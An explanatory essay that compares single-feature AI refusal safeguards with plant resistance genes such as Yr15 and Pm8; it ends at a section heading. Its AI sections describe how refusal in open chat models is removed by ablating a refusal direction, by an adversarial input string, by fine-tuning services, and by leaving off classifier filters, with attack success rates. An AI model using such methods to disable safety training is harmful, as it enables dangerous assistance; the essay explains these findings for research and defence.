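# Evidence that single-feature AI safeguards fall to one targeted change

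## What is a single-feature safeguard, and what counts as one targeted change?

A single-feature safeguard is a protection that depends on one recognisable property, either of the text a person sends to an AI model or of the model's internal state. Companies add protections to chat assistants such as ChatGPT to stop them from helping with, for instance, making a weapon, and researchers have found that some of these protections depend on a single such property. A targeted change is one narrow alteration aimed at that property. If the safeguard depends on the property, the change disables it, often with little effect on anything else the model does.

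Refusal, a model's trained behaviour of declining requests it classifies as harmful, is a clear example. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced this behaviour in 13 openly available chat models to one internal signal. Without that signal, the models almost never refused.

Wheat growers saw a comparable failure in 2025. In the late 1980s, breeders had crossed the gene *Yr15* from wild emmer into bread wheat, where it gave nearly complete protection against yellow rust, a fungal disease, for over three decades. Early in 2025, unusually heavy rust appeared in north-east England on varieties with high resistance ratings, and tests showed that the fungus could now infect plants carrying the gene, according to *First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust*. The John Innes Centre's *Rapid response launched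 to tackle new yellow rust strains threatening UK wheat* reports that more than 50% of UK wheat acreage was vulnerable. By the 2026 season, rust able to infect *Yr15* wheat had been found in 13 countries, according to the Global Rust Reference Center's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026*.

Plant pathologists have studied failures like that of *Yr15* since the 1940s, and their basic theory fits in a four-cell table. The theory is a useful model for the AI case, though how closely the two cases match is a separate question. Applying it requires knowing where a chat model's refusals come from.

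### Where refusal comes from

A chat model learns to refuse requests through training, not from a written rule. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, which takes weeks or months and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Some of that knowledge is dangerous, and the base model does not yet reliably refuse to share it.

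The habit comes from post-training, when developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a usually small set of new examples. They may show the model demonstrations of good answers. They may also have people rate its answers and train it to produce the kind they rate highly, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In adversarial training, developers create attacks on the model themselves and train it to refuse those too.

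Safety training of this sort mostly leaves the model's knowledge in place. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim supplement to the international report, distinguishes removing harmful material from the pre-training data, to try to keep a dangerous capability from forming, from training a model to refuse to use a capability it has. If someone strips the refusals from a model trained to refuse, the model still has the capability and will answer. Researchers call alignment shallow when safety training has changed mainly the first few words of a model's answer, so that the model has learned little more than to open with an apology.

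The last protection, a classifier filter, is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built two at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. The filters were meant to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single prompting strategy that gets past safeguards on most harmful questions in a domain. A jailbreak that works on only one question is much less useful to a novice who needs help with every step of a long process. On attack attempts not used to train the filters, the system refused over 95% with the filters and 14% without them, so most of the refusals in that test depended on the filters rather than the model's own training.

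### Activations and success rates

As a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. These differ for every text, while the model's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. A list of several thousand numbers fixes a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list, as north-east is a fixed mixture of north and east. The refusal direction is the direction along which the activations for refused and answered requests differ on average. Researchers test whether a direction affects the model's behaviour by ablation, which means removing the component of the activations along that direction and seeing which behaviour disappears. If the model stops refusing but can still do arithmetic, refusal probably depended on that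 component.

The usual score for an attack is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers despite its safeguards. In one comparison, Arditi and colleagues used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had a separate model judge each answer. The success rate needs to be compared with the rate when there is no attack. Without an attack, the smallest Llama-2 chat model in that comparison answered none of the harmful requests and one of the Qwen models answered 9.5%, so a 10% success rate would be a clear increase for the Llama model but almost no change for the Qwen model. Researchers often count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but a response without those phrases may be nonsense rather than a harmful answer.

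For that reason, experimenters often also measure the capability cost, which is how much accuracy or usefulness a model's answers lose when an attack gets past a safeguard. A safeguard that holds against a fixed list of old attacks may do much worse against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack in response.

### Resistance as a matching pair

The theory from plant pathology is called gene-for-gene. In the 1940s, H. H. Flor studied how flax inherits resistance to a rust fungus and how the fungus inherits virulence. He concluded that resistance depends on a pair of genes, one in each organism. In the modern interpretation, the plant's resistance gene (R gene) makes a product that recognises a particular pathogen molecule and triggers defence. The pathogen's gene for that molecule is called the avirulence gene (Avr gene). Resistance requires both matching genes,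 so the loss or alteration of either leads to disease. According to *Plant Disease Resistance Genes* (Hammond-Kosack and Jones, 1997), this holds for most pathogens that feed on living plant cells.

The name "avirulence gene" is misleading, because the gene's product often helps the pathogen infect. *Beyond Resistance Genes* (De Silva and Fernando, 2026) explains that a gene gets this name only when a plant's R gene recognises its product. The table below simplifies one from the textbook section *14.17 Genetic variation in pathogens and their hosts*.

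| | Pathogen has the matching Avr gene | Pathogen has lost or altered the Avr gene |
|---|---|---|
| **Plant has the R gene** | Resistance | Disease |
| **Plant lacks the R gene** | Disease | Disease |

Rice and its blast fungus are a real example. The rice gene *Pi-ta* recognises the product of the fungal gene *AVR-Pita1*. *Avirulence genes of Magnaporthe oryzae are a pathogen defense arsenal* (Wang, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes how strains gain virulence when a large deletion, or a piece of mobile DNA inserted into the gene, disables *AVR-Pita1*. Those strains have moved from the top left cell to the top right.

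Only one cell of the four is free of disease. The plant is better protected when it has two independent R genes and the pathogen has both matching Avr genes, because a single match is enough for resistance and the pathogen has to escape both. *Epidemiological and Evolutionary Outcomes in Gene-for-Gene and Matching Allele Models* (Thrall, Barrett and colleagues, 2016) describes this as resistance at one gene masking susceptibility at another. Breeders put several R genes into one variety for this reason and call the result a pyramid. Its counterpart in AI would be a safeguard that rests on several independent features.

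### Three places to make the change

Someone who wants a chat model to answer a harmful request can change the input, the model's activations or its weights. Changing the input, for example by rewording the request so that a filter no longer scores it as harmful, leaves the model as it was. Changing the activations alters the computation while it runs, and the effect lasts only as long as someone keeps intervening. Changing the weights, whether by fine-tuning or by direct editing, is permanent and affects every copy of the altered file. In the table, rewording resembles a move from left to right, since it changes the thing the safeguard should recognise. Changing activations or weights is closer to a move from top to bottom, since it changes the model, which corresponds to the plant.

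How the developer released the model determines which of these changes a person can make. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a business partner controls, and users reach it through a web page or a programming interface. Anyone can download and alter the parameters of an open-weight model.

| Place of change | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Any user, though the operator can screen requests | Anyone, with no outside screening |
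| Activations | The operator only | Anyone who runs the model |
| Weights | The developer; customers indirectly, where the company sells fine-tuning | Anyone who has downloaded them |

An ordinary user of a hosted model is therefore limited to the first row, while the operator can monitor several points, including the inputs, internal computations and outputs listed by Bengio and colleagues. Users can do more when the company offers a fine-tuning service. Some companies let customers submit examples and then train a version of the hosted model on them, so the customer changes the weights without ever seeing them. The literature review in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's safety training this way. Hosting therefore doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe from changes, but the company can still inspect the examples,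 refuse the job or withdraw the altered model.

With an open-weight model, every row is available, and whoever runs the model can leave off the classifier filter because it is a separate program. The developer cannot fix this after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the spread of risk after a release of weights as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove; the hardest to remove, at present, is careful filtering of the training data, which keeps the knowledge out of the model. An experiment on activations or weights therefore bears most directly on open-weight models. For a hosted model, it may show that the trained refusals are fragile without showing that any outsider could reach them.

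### How to count to one

Descriptions of these experiments often use the words "single" or "few", but they count different things. A single direction is one line through a space of thousands of dimensions, yet removing it can slightly change every number in the list it is removed from. Ten training examples are ten short texts used in one training run, which may slightly change billions of weights. "Few" also covers a range of sizes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* places work with a few examples alongside work with roughly one hundred. One rewording changes none of the model's stored weights, but it may replace every word of the request, and it must be redone for each new question unless it is part of a universal jailbreak.

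Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. The rewording that works is one change to the input, but the attacker may have tried nine others first. Reporting only the successful attempt makes the safeguard look weaker than it is.

So it makes little sense to ask whether a direction is a smaller change than ten examples. Changes in biology are just as hard to compare. A virus may escape an R gene by swapping one building block of a protein, while the blast fungus often deletes an entire gene. Flax rust carries two copies of each gene and must lose or alter both, because the plant can detect it from one recognisable copy. In the *Yr15* case, the UK survey showed which wheat lines the new rust could infect. This is strong evidence that recognition had failed, but the survey did not identify the change in the rust's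 DNA.

The aim of a change is a more reliable guide than its size to whether it counts as one targeted change. A change can reasonably count if it is of one kind, is made in one of the three places, and targets one feature the safeguard is supposed to depend on. A description of the change should also give its size in the relevant units (dimensions, examples or requests) and the number of attempts, if known.

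Classifying a safeguard as single-feature requires evidence beyond the fact that one change defeated it. Otherwise, the claim that single-feature safeguards fall to one change is true by definition, and no experiment could count against it. Such evidence could be that the safeguard survives a change of similar size aimed elsewhere, or that adding the feature to a harmless request makes the model refuse it. An experiment without such a check may still show that a safeguard is fragile, but it doesn't establish what the safeguard depended on.

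## How does one change in a pathogen defeat a resistance gene?

Flor paired resistance genes with avirulence genes before anyone knew what either kind of gene made. He bred both the plant and the parasite and inferred the pairing from the proportions of each type of offspring.

Flor crossed a flax variety that resisted a strain of rust with one that didn't, let the offspring fertilise themselves, and exposed the next generation to the same strain. When about three quarters of those plants resisted, this indicated a single resistance gene, with one copy enough for protection. He also crossed two rust strains, only one of which could infect a particular flax variety, and tested the second generation on that variety. If the variety had one resistance gene, about three quarters of the fungal offspring failed to infect it, as expected if a single fungal gene makes the rust recognisable and one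 working copy is enough for recognition.

Flax varieties with several resistance genes gave a stricter test. A rust has to escape every R gene in the plant to infect it, so by the same arithmetic only 1/4 × 1/4, or one in 16, of the second generation should be able to infect flax with two R genes, and only one in 64 should be able to infect flax with three. The number of fungal genes inferred from the counts matched the number of resistance genes in the plant, which is why the theory pairs them one to one.

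These ratios show how many genes are involved, but not what changed within them. The offspring appear in the same proportions whether two versions of a gene differ by a single DNA base or one version is missing altogether. Biologists needed methods that did not exist in the 1940s to find out how small the difference can be.

### From contact to cell death

Many R genes, including flax genes of the kind Flor studied, encode receptors inside the plant's cells. These receptors detect effectors, the proteins that a pathogen releases into the plant to aid infection. Some receptors bind the effector directly, while others respond to what it does to another plant protein.

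*A wheat resistosome defines common principles of immune receptor channels* (Förderer, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the structure of the receptor Sr35 bound to its effector, AvrSr35. Sr35 comes from einkorn, an old relative of bread wheat, and protects against stem rust. The team combined images of more than 200,000 frozen particles to reconstruct a five-pointed star of five receptors, each holding one AvrSr35.

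AvrSr35 attaches near one end of a long, curved region of the receptor. In a resting receptor, another part of the molecule occupies some of the space AvrSr35 needs, so AvrSr35 probably pushes that part aside. The receptor can then swap the small molecule it holds at rest, ADP, for energy-rich ATP, and five receptors lock together into a star. The star forms a channel that lets calcium and other positively charged ions through, and the cell dies. Rust fungi feed only on living cells, so the death of the cells under attack stops the infection. The pushing-aside step is less certain than the star because the shape of the resting receptor comes from a computer prediction.

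Several experiments support this account. Förderer and colleagues put the receptor and the effector into insect cells, which contained no other plant proteins, and the cells died. In frog eggs, the pair produced an electric current that neither produced alone, and receptor changes that impaired binding eliminated the current. The team also transplanted Sr35's binding region into two barley receptors that normally respond to powdery mildew. The hybrids killed cells in response to AvrSr35.

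The binding region therefore determines what the plant detects, while the rest of the receptor works in much the same way for any target. A pathogen that avoids binding doesn't have to interfere with the later steps, because binding is what triggers them.

### How small an escape can be

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and one of the smallest changes to it is a swap of one amino acid for another. A single swap is enough for AvrSr50, another stem rust effector, to escape the receptor Sr50, according to experiments by Chen and colleagues cited in *Evasion of wheat resistance gene Lr15 recognition by the leaf rust fungus* (Cui, Shen and colleagues, 2024).

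Bourras, Kunz and colleagues (2019), in *The AvrPm3-Pm3 effector-NLR interactions control both race-specific resistance and host-specificity*, tested a larger number of single swaps. They studied two powdery mildew effectors that different versions of the wheat gene *Pm3* recognise, and took 21 swaps from differences among mildew samples from around the world. They introduced each swap separately, then produced the altered effector together with its receptor in the leaves of a tobacco relative. A patch of dying leaf meant that the receptor had recognised the effector. Twelve of the 21 swaps ended recognition.

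By contrast, Cui and colleagues found that no single change was enough for AvrLr15, an effector of wheat leaf rust, to escape detection by the resistance gene *Lr15*. They injected the purified protein into 42 wheat lines, each with a different leaf rust resistance gene, and only the line carrying *Lr15* reacted. They then sequenced the effector gene in 25 samples of the fungus. The ten samples that could infect *Lr15* wheat all had the same four changes in the protein, three amino acid substitutions and one deletion. A protein with all four changes caused no cell death, but each version with only one of them still did.

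| Effector | Single changes tested | Combinations tested |
|---|---|---|
| AvrSr50 (stem rust) | One was enough to end recognition | |
| AvrPm3b2/c2 (powdery mildew) | 4 of 7 ended recognition | |
| AvrPm3d3 (powdery mildew) | 8 of 14 ended recognition | |
| AvrSr35 (stem rust) | Two weakened recognition, the others had no effect | Three pairs ended recognition |
| AvrLr15 (leaf rust) | None of 4 ended recognition | Two pairs did not end recognition; all four changes together did |

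A randomly chosen swap would probably help the fungus escape less often than the powdery mildew figures suggest. Bourras and colleagues took their swaps from living mildew populations, where wheat with *Pm3* genes had been killing off recognisable strains for years, so swaps that help the fungus escape should be over-represented. Some of the 14 swaps in AvrPm3d3 very likely came from a near-identical neighbouring gene whose product the wheat receptor does not recognise.

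For AvrLr15, Cui and colleagues conclude that the fungus needs all four alterations at once, but they tested only two of the six possible pairs and none of the four possible triples, so three alterations might be enough. Even so, no single alteration was enough, unlike in AvrSr50.

A study of flax rust, the fungus Flor worked on, may explain the difference. *Intramolecular Interaction Influences Binding of the Flax L5 and L6 Resistance Proteins* (Ravensdale, Bernoux and colleagues, 2012) compares two flax receptors that recognise the same rust effector, AvrL567. Both receptors touch AvrL567 at several points, and each point strengthens the bond. Changing one amino acid in AvrL567 ended recognition by L6 without affecting L5. In one series of tests, it took three changes at once to end recognition by L5, and those three did not affect L6. A different single change almost ended recognition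 by both receptors.

The team also found that the same swap could matter in one natural version of the effector but not in another, presumably because the second version had stronger contacts elsewhere. The number of changes a pathogen needs to escape therefore depends on the receptor and on the version of the effector the pathogen starts with.

Oilseed rape has a similar pair of receptors. *Complex Interactions between Fungal Avirulence Genes and Their Corresponding Plant Resistance Genes* (Petit-Houdenot and Fudal, 2017) describes an effector of the stem canker fungus that both *Rlm4* and *Rlm7* recognise. A single substitution in this effector lets the fungus evade *Rlm4*, but plants with *Rlm7* still resist it.

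### Escape by losing the effector

Counting swaps is useful only for a pathogen that keeps its effector. If the pathogen can do without the effector, a single mutation that stops production of the protein can let it escape recognition, however many contact points the receptor uses.

*The broad use of the Pm8 resistance gene in wheat* (Kunz, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2023) cites a laboratory search for mutations that let stem rust escape Sr35. Of the 15 mutations, 12 cut the AvrSr35 protein short, one disrupted the processing of the gene's RNA, and two changed the same amino acid. The single amino acid swaps that Förderer and colleagues tried in AvrSr35 were not enough for escape, but the protein has at least one position where a swap is enough, and many where a mutation destroys the whole protein. A stem rust strain that escapes both Sr35 and Sr50 caused an epidemic in Sicily in 2017.

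The same route may work for AvrLr15. When Cui and colleagues reduced the activity of its gene by roughly three quarters, a rust strain that *Lr15* normally stops produced more spores on *Lr15* wheat. They also mention an Australian strain that infects such wheat even though it has the recognisable form of the gene. They guess that the gene is inactive in that strain. If so, switching off one gene was enough for the strain to infect *Lr15* wheat, without the four alterations in the protein.

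The change that defeats a resistance gene can also lie outside the matching pair of genes. Bourras and colleagues showed that a second mildew protein, SvrPm3, weakens the plant's response to the effectors that *Pm3* receptors recognise. One mildew strain has a fully recognisable AvrPm3b2/c2 but still infects wheat carrying *Pm3b*, because it also has the active form of SvrPm3. Petit-Houdenot and Fudal report the same kind of masking in the stem canker fungus. Flor's table of matching pairs does not account for a third gene like this, and a breeder who looked only at the Avr gene would wrongly predict resistance.

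### Three breakdowns in the field

In the 1990s, breeders released oilseed rape carrying *Rlm1*, a gene for resistance to stem canker. The resistance lasted three years, according to Petit-Houdenot and Fudal. *Breeding and management of major resistance genes to stem canker/blackleg in Brassica* (Vasquez-Teuber, Rouxel and colleagues, 2024) dates the breakdown in France to 1999. The fungus escaped mostly by losing the matching gene, *AvrLm1*, along with a long stretch of DNA around it. *AvrLm1* sits alone in a region full of repeated sequences, a type of location that Vasquez-Teuber and colleagues list among the features that make escape easier.

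The loss of *AvrLm1* also let the pathogen overcome a second oilseed rape gene, *LepR3*, which recognises the same effector as *Rlm1*. By the time *LepR3* reached Australian fields in 2000, earlier *Rlm1* varieties had already favoured strains without *AvrLm1*, and *LepR3* failed in parts of the country within about two or three years.

*Pm8*, a gene against powdery mildew, came into wheat from rye in the 1930s, when breeders replaced part of a wheat chromosome with a piece of rye chromosome. The rye piece also brought higher yields and genes against three other diseases. Growers adopted the resulting varieties from the 1960s, and by 1998 half of the high-yielding lines at CIMMYT, the international wheat and maize breeding centre, carried the rye segment. *Pm8* usually failed within a few years of large-scale planting, but it stayed in wheat because breeders could not separate it from the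 useful genes next to it.

Kunz and colleagues traced this breakdown to the fungal gene *AvrPm8*, which they identified by comparing 79 mildew samples. They then read the gene in 219 samples from around the world and found 17 variants that escape *Pm8*. Two swap the same amino acid. The other 15 remove the gene or damage it so that the fungus cannot make the normal protein. Sixteen of the variants appeared only in particular regions, some in a single sample, which suggests that they arose recently and locally.

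The remaining variant, one of the two swaps, occurs worldwide. The same DNA change is also present in rye mildew, which separated from wheat mildew roughly 200,000 years ago. Kunz and colleagues conclude that the mutation is probably much older than the use of *Pm8* in wheat, and that planting *Pm8* made an existing variant common. Of 97 Chinese samples, 74 had this old variant, 17 had one of eight local variants, and only six were still recognisable.

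*Yr15* lasted much longer. In tests it had resisted a worldwide collection of more than 3,000 rust samples, according to *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025), an announcement by AHDB, Britain's farm levy board. The first unusual infections appeared in late March 2025 in a trial near Sunderland. Similar patterns followed in southern Scotland and then down the east coast as far as East Anglia, and on 29 May AHDB announced that the gene had failed. DNA markers showed that several of the affected varieties still had the gene, so they had not simply lost it during breeding.

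*First Large-Scale Breakdown of Yr15 Resistance to Wheat Yellow Rust* compared gene activity and sequence in two samples and found that the strains probably evolved from a rust lineage already present in Britain. The count of 13 European countries by 2026 includes Norway, Poland, Hungary and Austria, where the Global Rust Reference Center had observations from field plots but was still running laboratory tests when it announced them. Those tests confirmed all the comparable samples from 2025, so they will probably confirm these four as well.

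How the rust escaped *Yr15* is much less clear than how mildew escaped *Pm8*. Nobody appears to have identified the matching Avr gene. *Yr15* is also an unusual R gene because it encodes a tandem kinase, a protein with two linked enzyme-like parts, rather than a receptor like Sr35, according to *Cloning of the wheat Yr15 resistance gene sheds light on the plant tandem kinase-pseudokinase family*. Researchers know few of the effectors that tandem kinases recognise. They have found one for a related wheat protein, WTK4, and *An HMA-like integrated domain in the wheat tandem kinase WTK4* reports that powdery mildew can escape when the effector's gene mutates or becomes less active.

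The yellow rust lineage that gave rise to the new strains has a candidate effector. *Virulence gains in the Puccinia striiformis f. sp. tritici PstS10 lineage* links loss of the effector's activity to heavier infection on a group of related wheat varieties. But the resistance gene that would recognise the effector is still unknown, and no evidence so far ties the effector to *Yr15*.

It is therefore reasonable to guess that a single change defeated *Yr15*, but this has not been shown. The new strain may also have changed in other ways. When the Global Rust Reference Center exposed seedlings of more than 120 European varieties to eight yellow rust strains, the new strain seemed to cause more disease across a wider range of varieties than the others. The centre does not yet know whether the strain also escapes other, undetected resistance genes or is just fitter.

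### Planted area, pathogen numbers and old variants

An escape mutation helps a pathogen only on plants that carry the resistance gene, so its advantage grows with the share of the crop that carries the gene. Suppose spores land at random, a share *p* of the crop has the gene, and the escaped strain is otherwise as fit as the original. The original can reproduce only on the remaining 1 − *p* of the crop, while the escaped strain can reproduce on all of it. The ratio of escaped to original spores then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*) in each generation.

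If the escaped strain starts at one spore in a million, it becomes as common as the original after about 131 generations when a tenth of the crop has the gene, 20 when half has it, and six when nine tenths has it. The calculation is crude, because real spores mostly land near where they started, and a change that escapes the gene but weakens the pathogen, as with the rice gene *Xa7*, spreads more slowly or not at all. But it shows why a widely planted gene can fail quickly after years of apparent safety.

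Over half of Britain's wheat area was vulnerable, which put the country well into the dangerous range with *Yr15*. The John Innes Centre and its partners included the three most widely grown varieties among the vulnerable ones. Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026) attributes the selection pressure behind the gene's breakdown to the large area planted with varieties carrying it.

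A larger pathogen population is more likely to contain a spore that can escape a resistance gene. Suppose that a mutation disabling a given Avr gene arises in one spore in ten million. A population that releases a trillion spores will then contain about 100,000 mutants. If escape required two such independent mutations, only one spore in 100 trillion would have both, and the same population would probably contain none. This is the reasoning behind pyramids of resistance genes. But a strain can also acquire the mutations one at a time, picking up the first on plants where it makes no difference.

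That may be how leaf rust acquired its four changes in AvrLr15. The partial sets that Cui and colleagues tested would not have helped the fungus on *Lr15* wheat, so the early changes presumably arose on wheat without the gene.

A pathogen doesn't have to wait for a new mutation if a variant that escapes the resistance gene already exists. The mildew population already contained such a variant when *Pm8* was introduced, and earlier planting had already changed the canker fungus before *LepR3* was introduced. Escape variants may also have been present before *Rlm1*. In Europe, the stem canker fungus goes through essentially one round of infection a year, so three years allowed only about three generations. By the calculation above, an escape variant starting at one in a million would have reached only one in a thousand by then, even with nine tenths of the crop carrying *Rlm1*. Either strains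 without *AvrLm1* were not rare when the gene was introduced, or they built up much faster in some fields than an average across the whole crop suggests.

Some strains of yellow rust could overcome *Yr15* long before 2025. GRDC, Australia's grain research funder, lists occasional strains virulent to the gene, though none since 2003. Those strains did not become dominant, and the British outbreak seems to have come from new diversification in a common lineage rather than from the return of an old strain.

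The rye segment that brought *Pm8* into wheat also carried *Sr31*, a gene against stem rust, so farmers planted both genes on exactly the same land. *Pm8* failed within a few years in many regions, whereas *Sr31* held for more than 30 years, until a strain called Ug99 appeared in Uganda. Kunz and colleagues trace Ug99 to a single event in which two rusts exchanged nuclei. Planted area therefore doesn't determine how easily a pathogen produces a strain that escapes a resistance gene, although it does give such a strain its advantage.

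### A single gene that recognises nothing

The barley resistance *mlo* also depends on one gene, but it has lasted far longer than *Pm8* or *Rlm1*. European growers have relied on it against powdery mildew since 1979, and the fungus has not overcome it on any large scale. Resistant plants have only defective copies of a normal barley gene, *Mlo*, which makes a protein the fungus needs to enter a leaf cell. Without that working protein, most of the fungus's attempts fail at the cell wall, before it can start to feed.

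The protection from *mlo* does not depend on detecting any fungal molecule, so the fungus cannot escape it by altering or losing one. It would have to acquire another way into the cell. Mutations destroy abilities far more often than they create them. In the breakdown of *Pm8*, for example, 15 of the 17 escapes that Kunz and colleagues found were different ways of disabling one fungal gene. No similarly easy way to escape *mlo* is known.

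This resistance also harms the barley plant, because the missing protein has other functions. Barley with *mlo* tends to develop spots of dead leaf tissue without any infection, and its leaves may age early. Both can reduce yield. Breeders have limited the damage by moving the defective gene into varieties that tolerate it better. Barley with *mlo* is also more susceptible to some other fungi, including the one that causes Ramularia leaf spot, which has become a serious problem in European barley.

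## Does refusal rest on a single direction inside the model?

The best candidate for a single feature that triggers refusal in a chat model is the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on requests it refuses and on requests it answers. But average activations differ in some direction between any two groups of texts, whether or not the model uses that direction. Showing that refusals depend on the refusal direction therefore requires an experiment that changes the activations along it.

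### A decision that depends on one number

In a hypothetical model, the activations consist of only two numbers. The first is high for requests like those the model learned to refuse. The second reflects something unrelated, such as how long an answer the user wants. A harmful request produces (7, 2) and a harmless one produces (1, 3). The model refuses whenever the first number is above 5, so it refuses the harmful request and answers the harmless one.

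Now suppose the first number is always zero. The harmful request becomes (0, 2), and the model never refuses any request because the first number can't rise above 5. The second number doesn't change, so anything that depends on it works as before. If we instead add 6 to the first number, the harmless request becomes (7, 3), and the model refuses it.

In a real model, the component is a fixed mixture of thousands of numbers, but the same logic applies. If refusals depend only on how much of that mixture is present, and that amount is always zero, the model cannot refuse.

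The removal would fail if the model refused whenever either number was above 5 and harmful requests raised both, because the second number could still trigger a refusal after the first had gone to zero. Such a model would be like a plant with several resistance genes, and some researchers try to train models to spread refusal out this way. Only experiments can show which rule ordinary chat models are closer to.

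### Removing the direction and adding it

Arditi and colleagues made both changes in 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models' developers had used two kinds of safety training. The team gave each model 100 harmful requests before and after removing a single direction from its activations. The models refused nearly all the requests before the removal and far fewer after it. A separate safety model classified many of the altered models' answers as unsafe.

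The team then added the direction to the models' activations for 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse them. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, one of the Gemma models replied that it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues call the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal, and either claim could be true without the other. The direction is necessary if the model cannot refuse without it, so removing it tests that claim. It is sufficient if adding it is enough to make the model refuse. Adding it to a harmless request tests this, since nothing in the request itself calls for a refusal.

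The second test makes the result much more convincing, because an intervention that simply damaged a model might stop it from refusing but would be unlikely to make it decline to discuss yoga. Both claims apply only to the models and requests tested, and the first needs further qualification.

### What a system prompt changes

A system prompt is text an operator places before the conversation, often to tell the model how to behave. Arditi and colleagues measured attack success on the 159 HarmBench requests with and without each model's default system prompt. Removing the direction had very different effects in the two model families they compared.

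| Model | Unaltered, with system prompt | Direction removed, with system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had one. Something in Llama-2 other than this direction must therefore be able to prevent harmful answers, though not necessarily by refusing. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models.

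Llama-2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's is minimal. Further tests by Arditi and colleagues suggested that this difference in wording does not fully explain the gap between the two model families, and that they may differ in how they respond to system prompts in general.

The system prompt does little to protect an open-weight model, because whoever runs the model can leave it out. On a hosted model, the operator controls the prompt, but an outsider cannot remove the direction anyway. The 79.9% figure is therefore a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve, while the 22.6% figure is better evidence about how the model works.

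An attacker can also suppress the refusal direction through the input alone. Arditi and colleagues studied a meaningless string of text that stops the smallest Qwen model from refusing when added to the end of a harmful request. The string reduced activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left them high. The team examined only one model and one string, but the result shows that changing the input can disable the same feature as changing the activations.

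### Cones of directions

If a model had only one refusal direction, no direction at right angles to it should also suppress refusal when removed and cause it when added. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for other directions with these effects and found whole sets of them, which they call concept cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

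A cone starts from a few directions at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and contains every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no amount λ is negative and at least one is above zero. With north and east as the starting directions, the cone is the quarter of the map between them. With three starting directions, it is like the space that opens out from the corner of a room.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. To check that the directions in each cone affected refusal, they drew 256 at random and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. The effect weakened as the number of dimensions grew, and it weakened faster in smaller models. Larger models may have room for more such directions because their activations contain more numbers, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter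 one. In the smallest Gemma model, going beyond four dimensions brought no further gain.

A cone does not necessarily give the model several safeguards, because removing any one of its directions can be enough to stop refusal. Suppose we change the two-number model so that it refuses whenever its two numbers add up to more than 5. A harmful request produces (4, 3), a total of 7, and a harmless one produces (1, 3), a total of 4. Setting the first number to zero lowers the harmful total to 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it to 4. Either change stops the refusal, and so does removing any direction between the two. Adding 2 units of any of these directions to the harmless request raises its total to at least 6, so the model refuses it.

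This made-up model has a two-dimensional cone of refusal directions but makes only one decision, based on one total. Plants with several stacked resistance (R) genes are the opposite case, because a pathogen must escape every gene to defeat them. When removing any one of several directions is enough to defeat refusal, more directions give an attacker more targets.

The stronger evidence for several mechanisms comes from a test of independence. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. Removing one does not immediately change the component along the other, but a model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and later layers can mix what was separate in earlier ones. In one Gemma model, Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either of two such directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore adopted a stricter definition, under which two directions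 are independent if removing one does not change how closely the activations line up with the other at any layer.

Several directions passed this test, and removing any one of them bypassed refusal more often than removing a random direction did. They were also independent of the original refusal direction, so refusals can fail while that direction remains active. In the smallest Gemma model, attacks succeeded more often as the team removed more of the independent directions together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original direction alone. Removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, did not produce this improvement. Altered inputs that suppressed one of the independent directions bypassed refusal 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction did.

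Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. Their results rule out the simplest account, in which refusals depend only on the original direction. They distinguish less clearly between separate mechanisms and one decision that adds up several contributions. In the made-up model, the second number is 3 for harmful and harmless requests alike, so it doesn't contribute to the average difference between them, yet removing it stops the refusal. The model would still refuse a more strongly harmful request, say (6, 3), after that removal, but not after the removal of both numbers. Removing more directions would therefore prevent more refusals even though the model makes only one decision. The team also used the same set of target responses to search for all its directions, and it acknowledges that this may have caused it to miss mechanisms that work differently.

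### Eleven kinds of refusal

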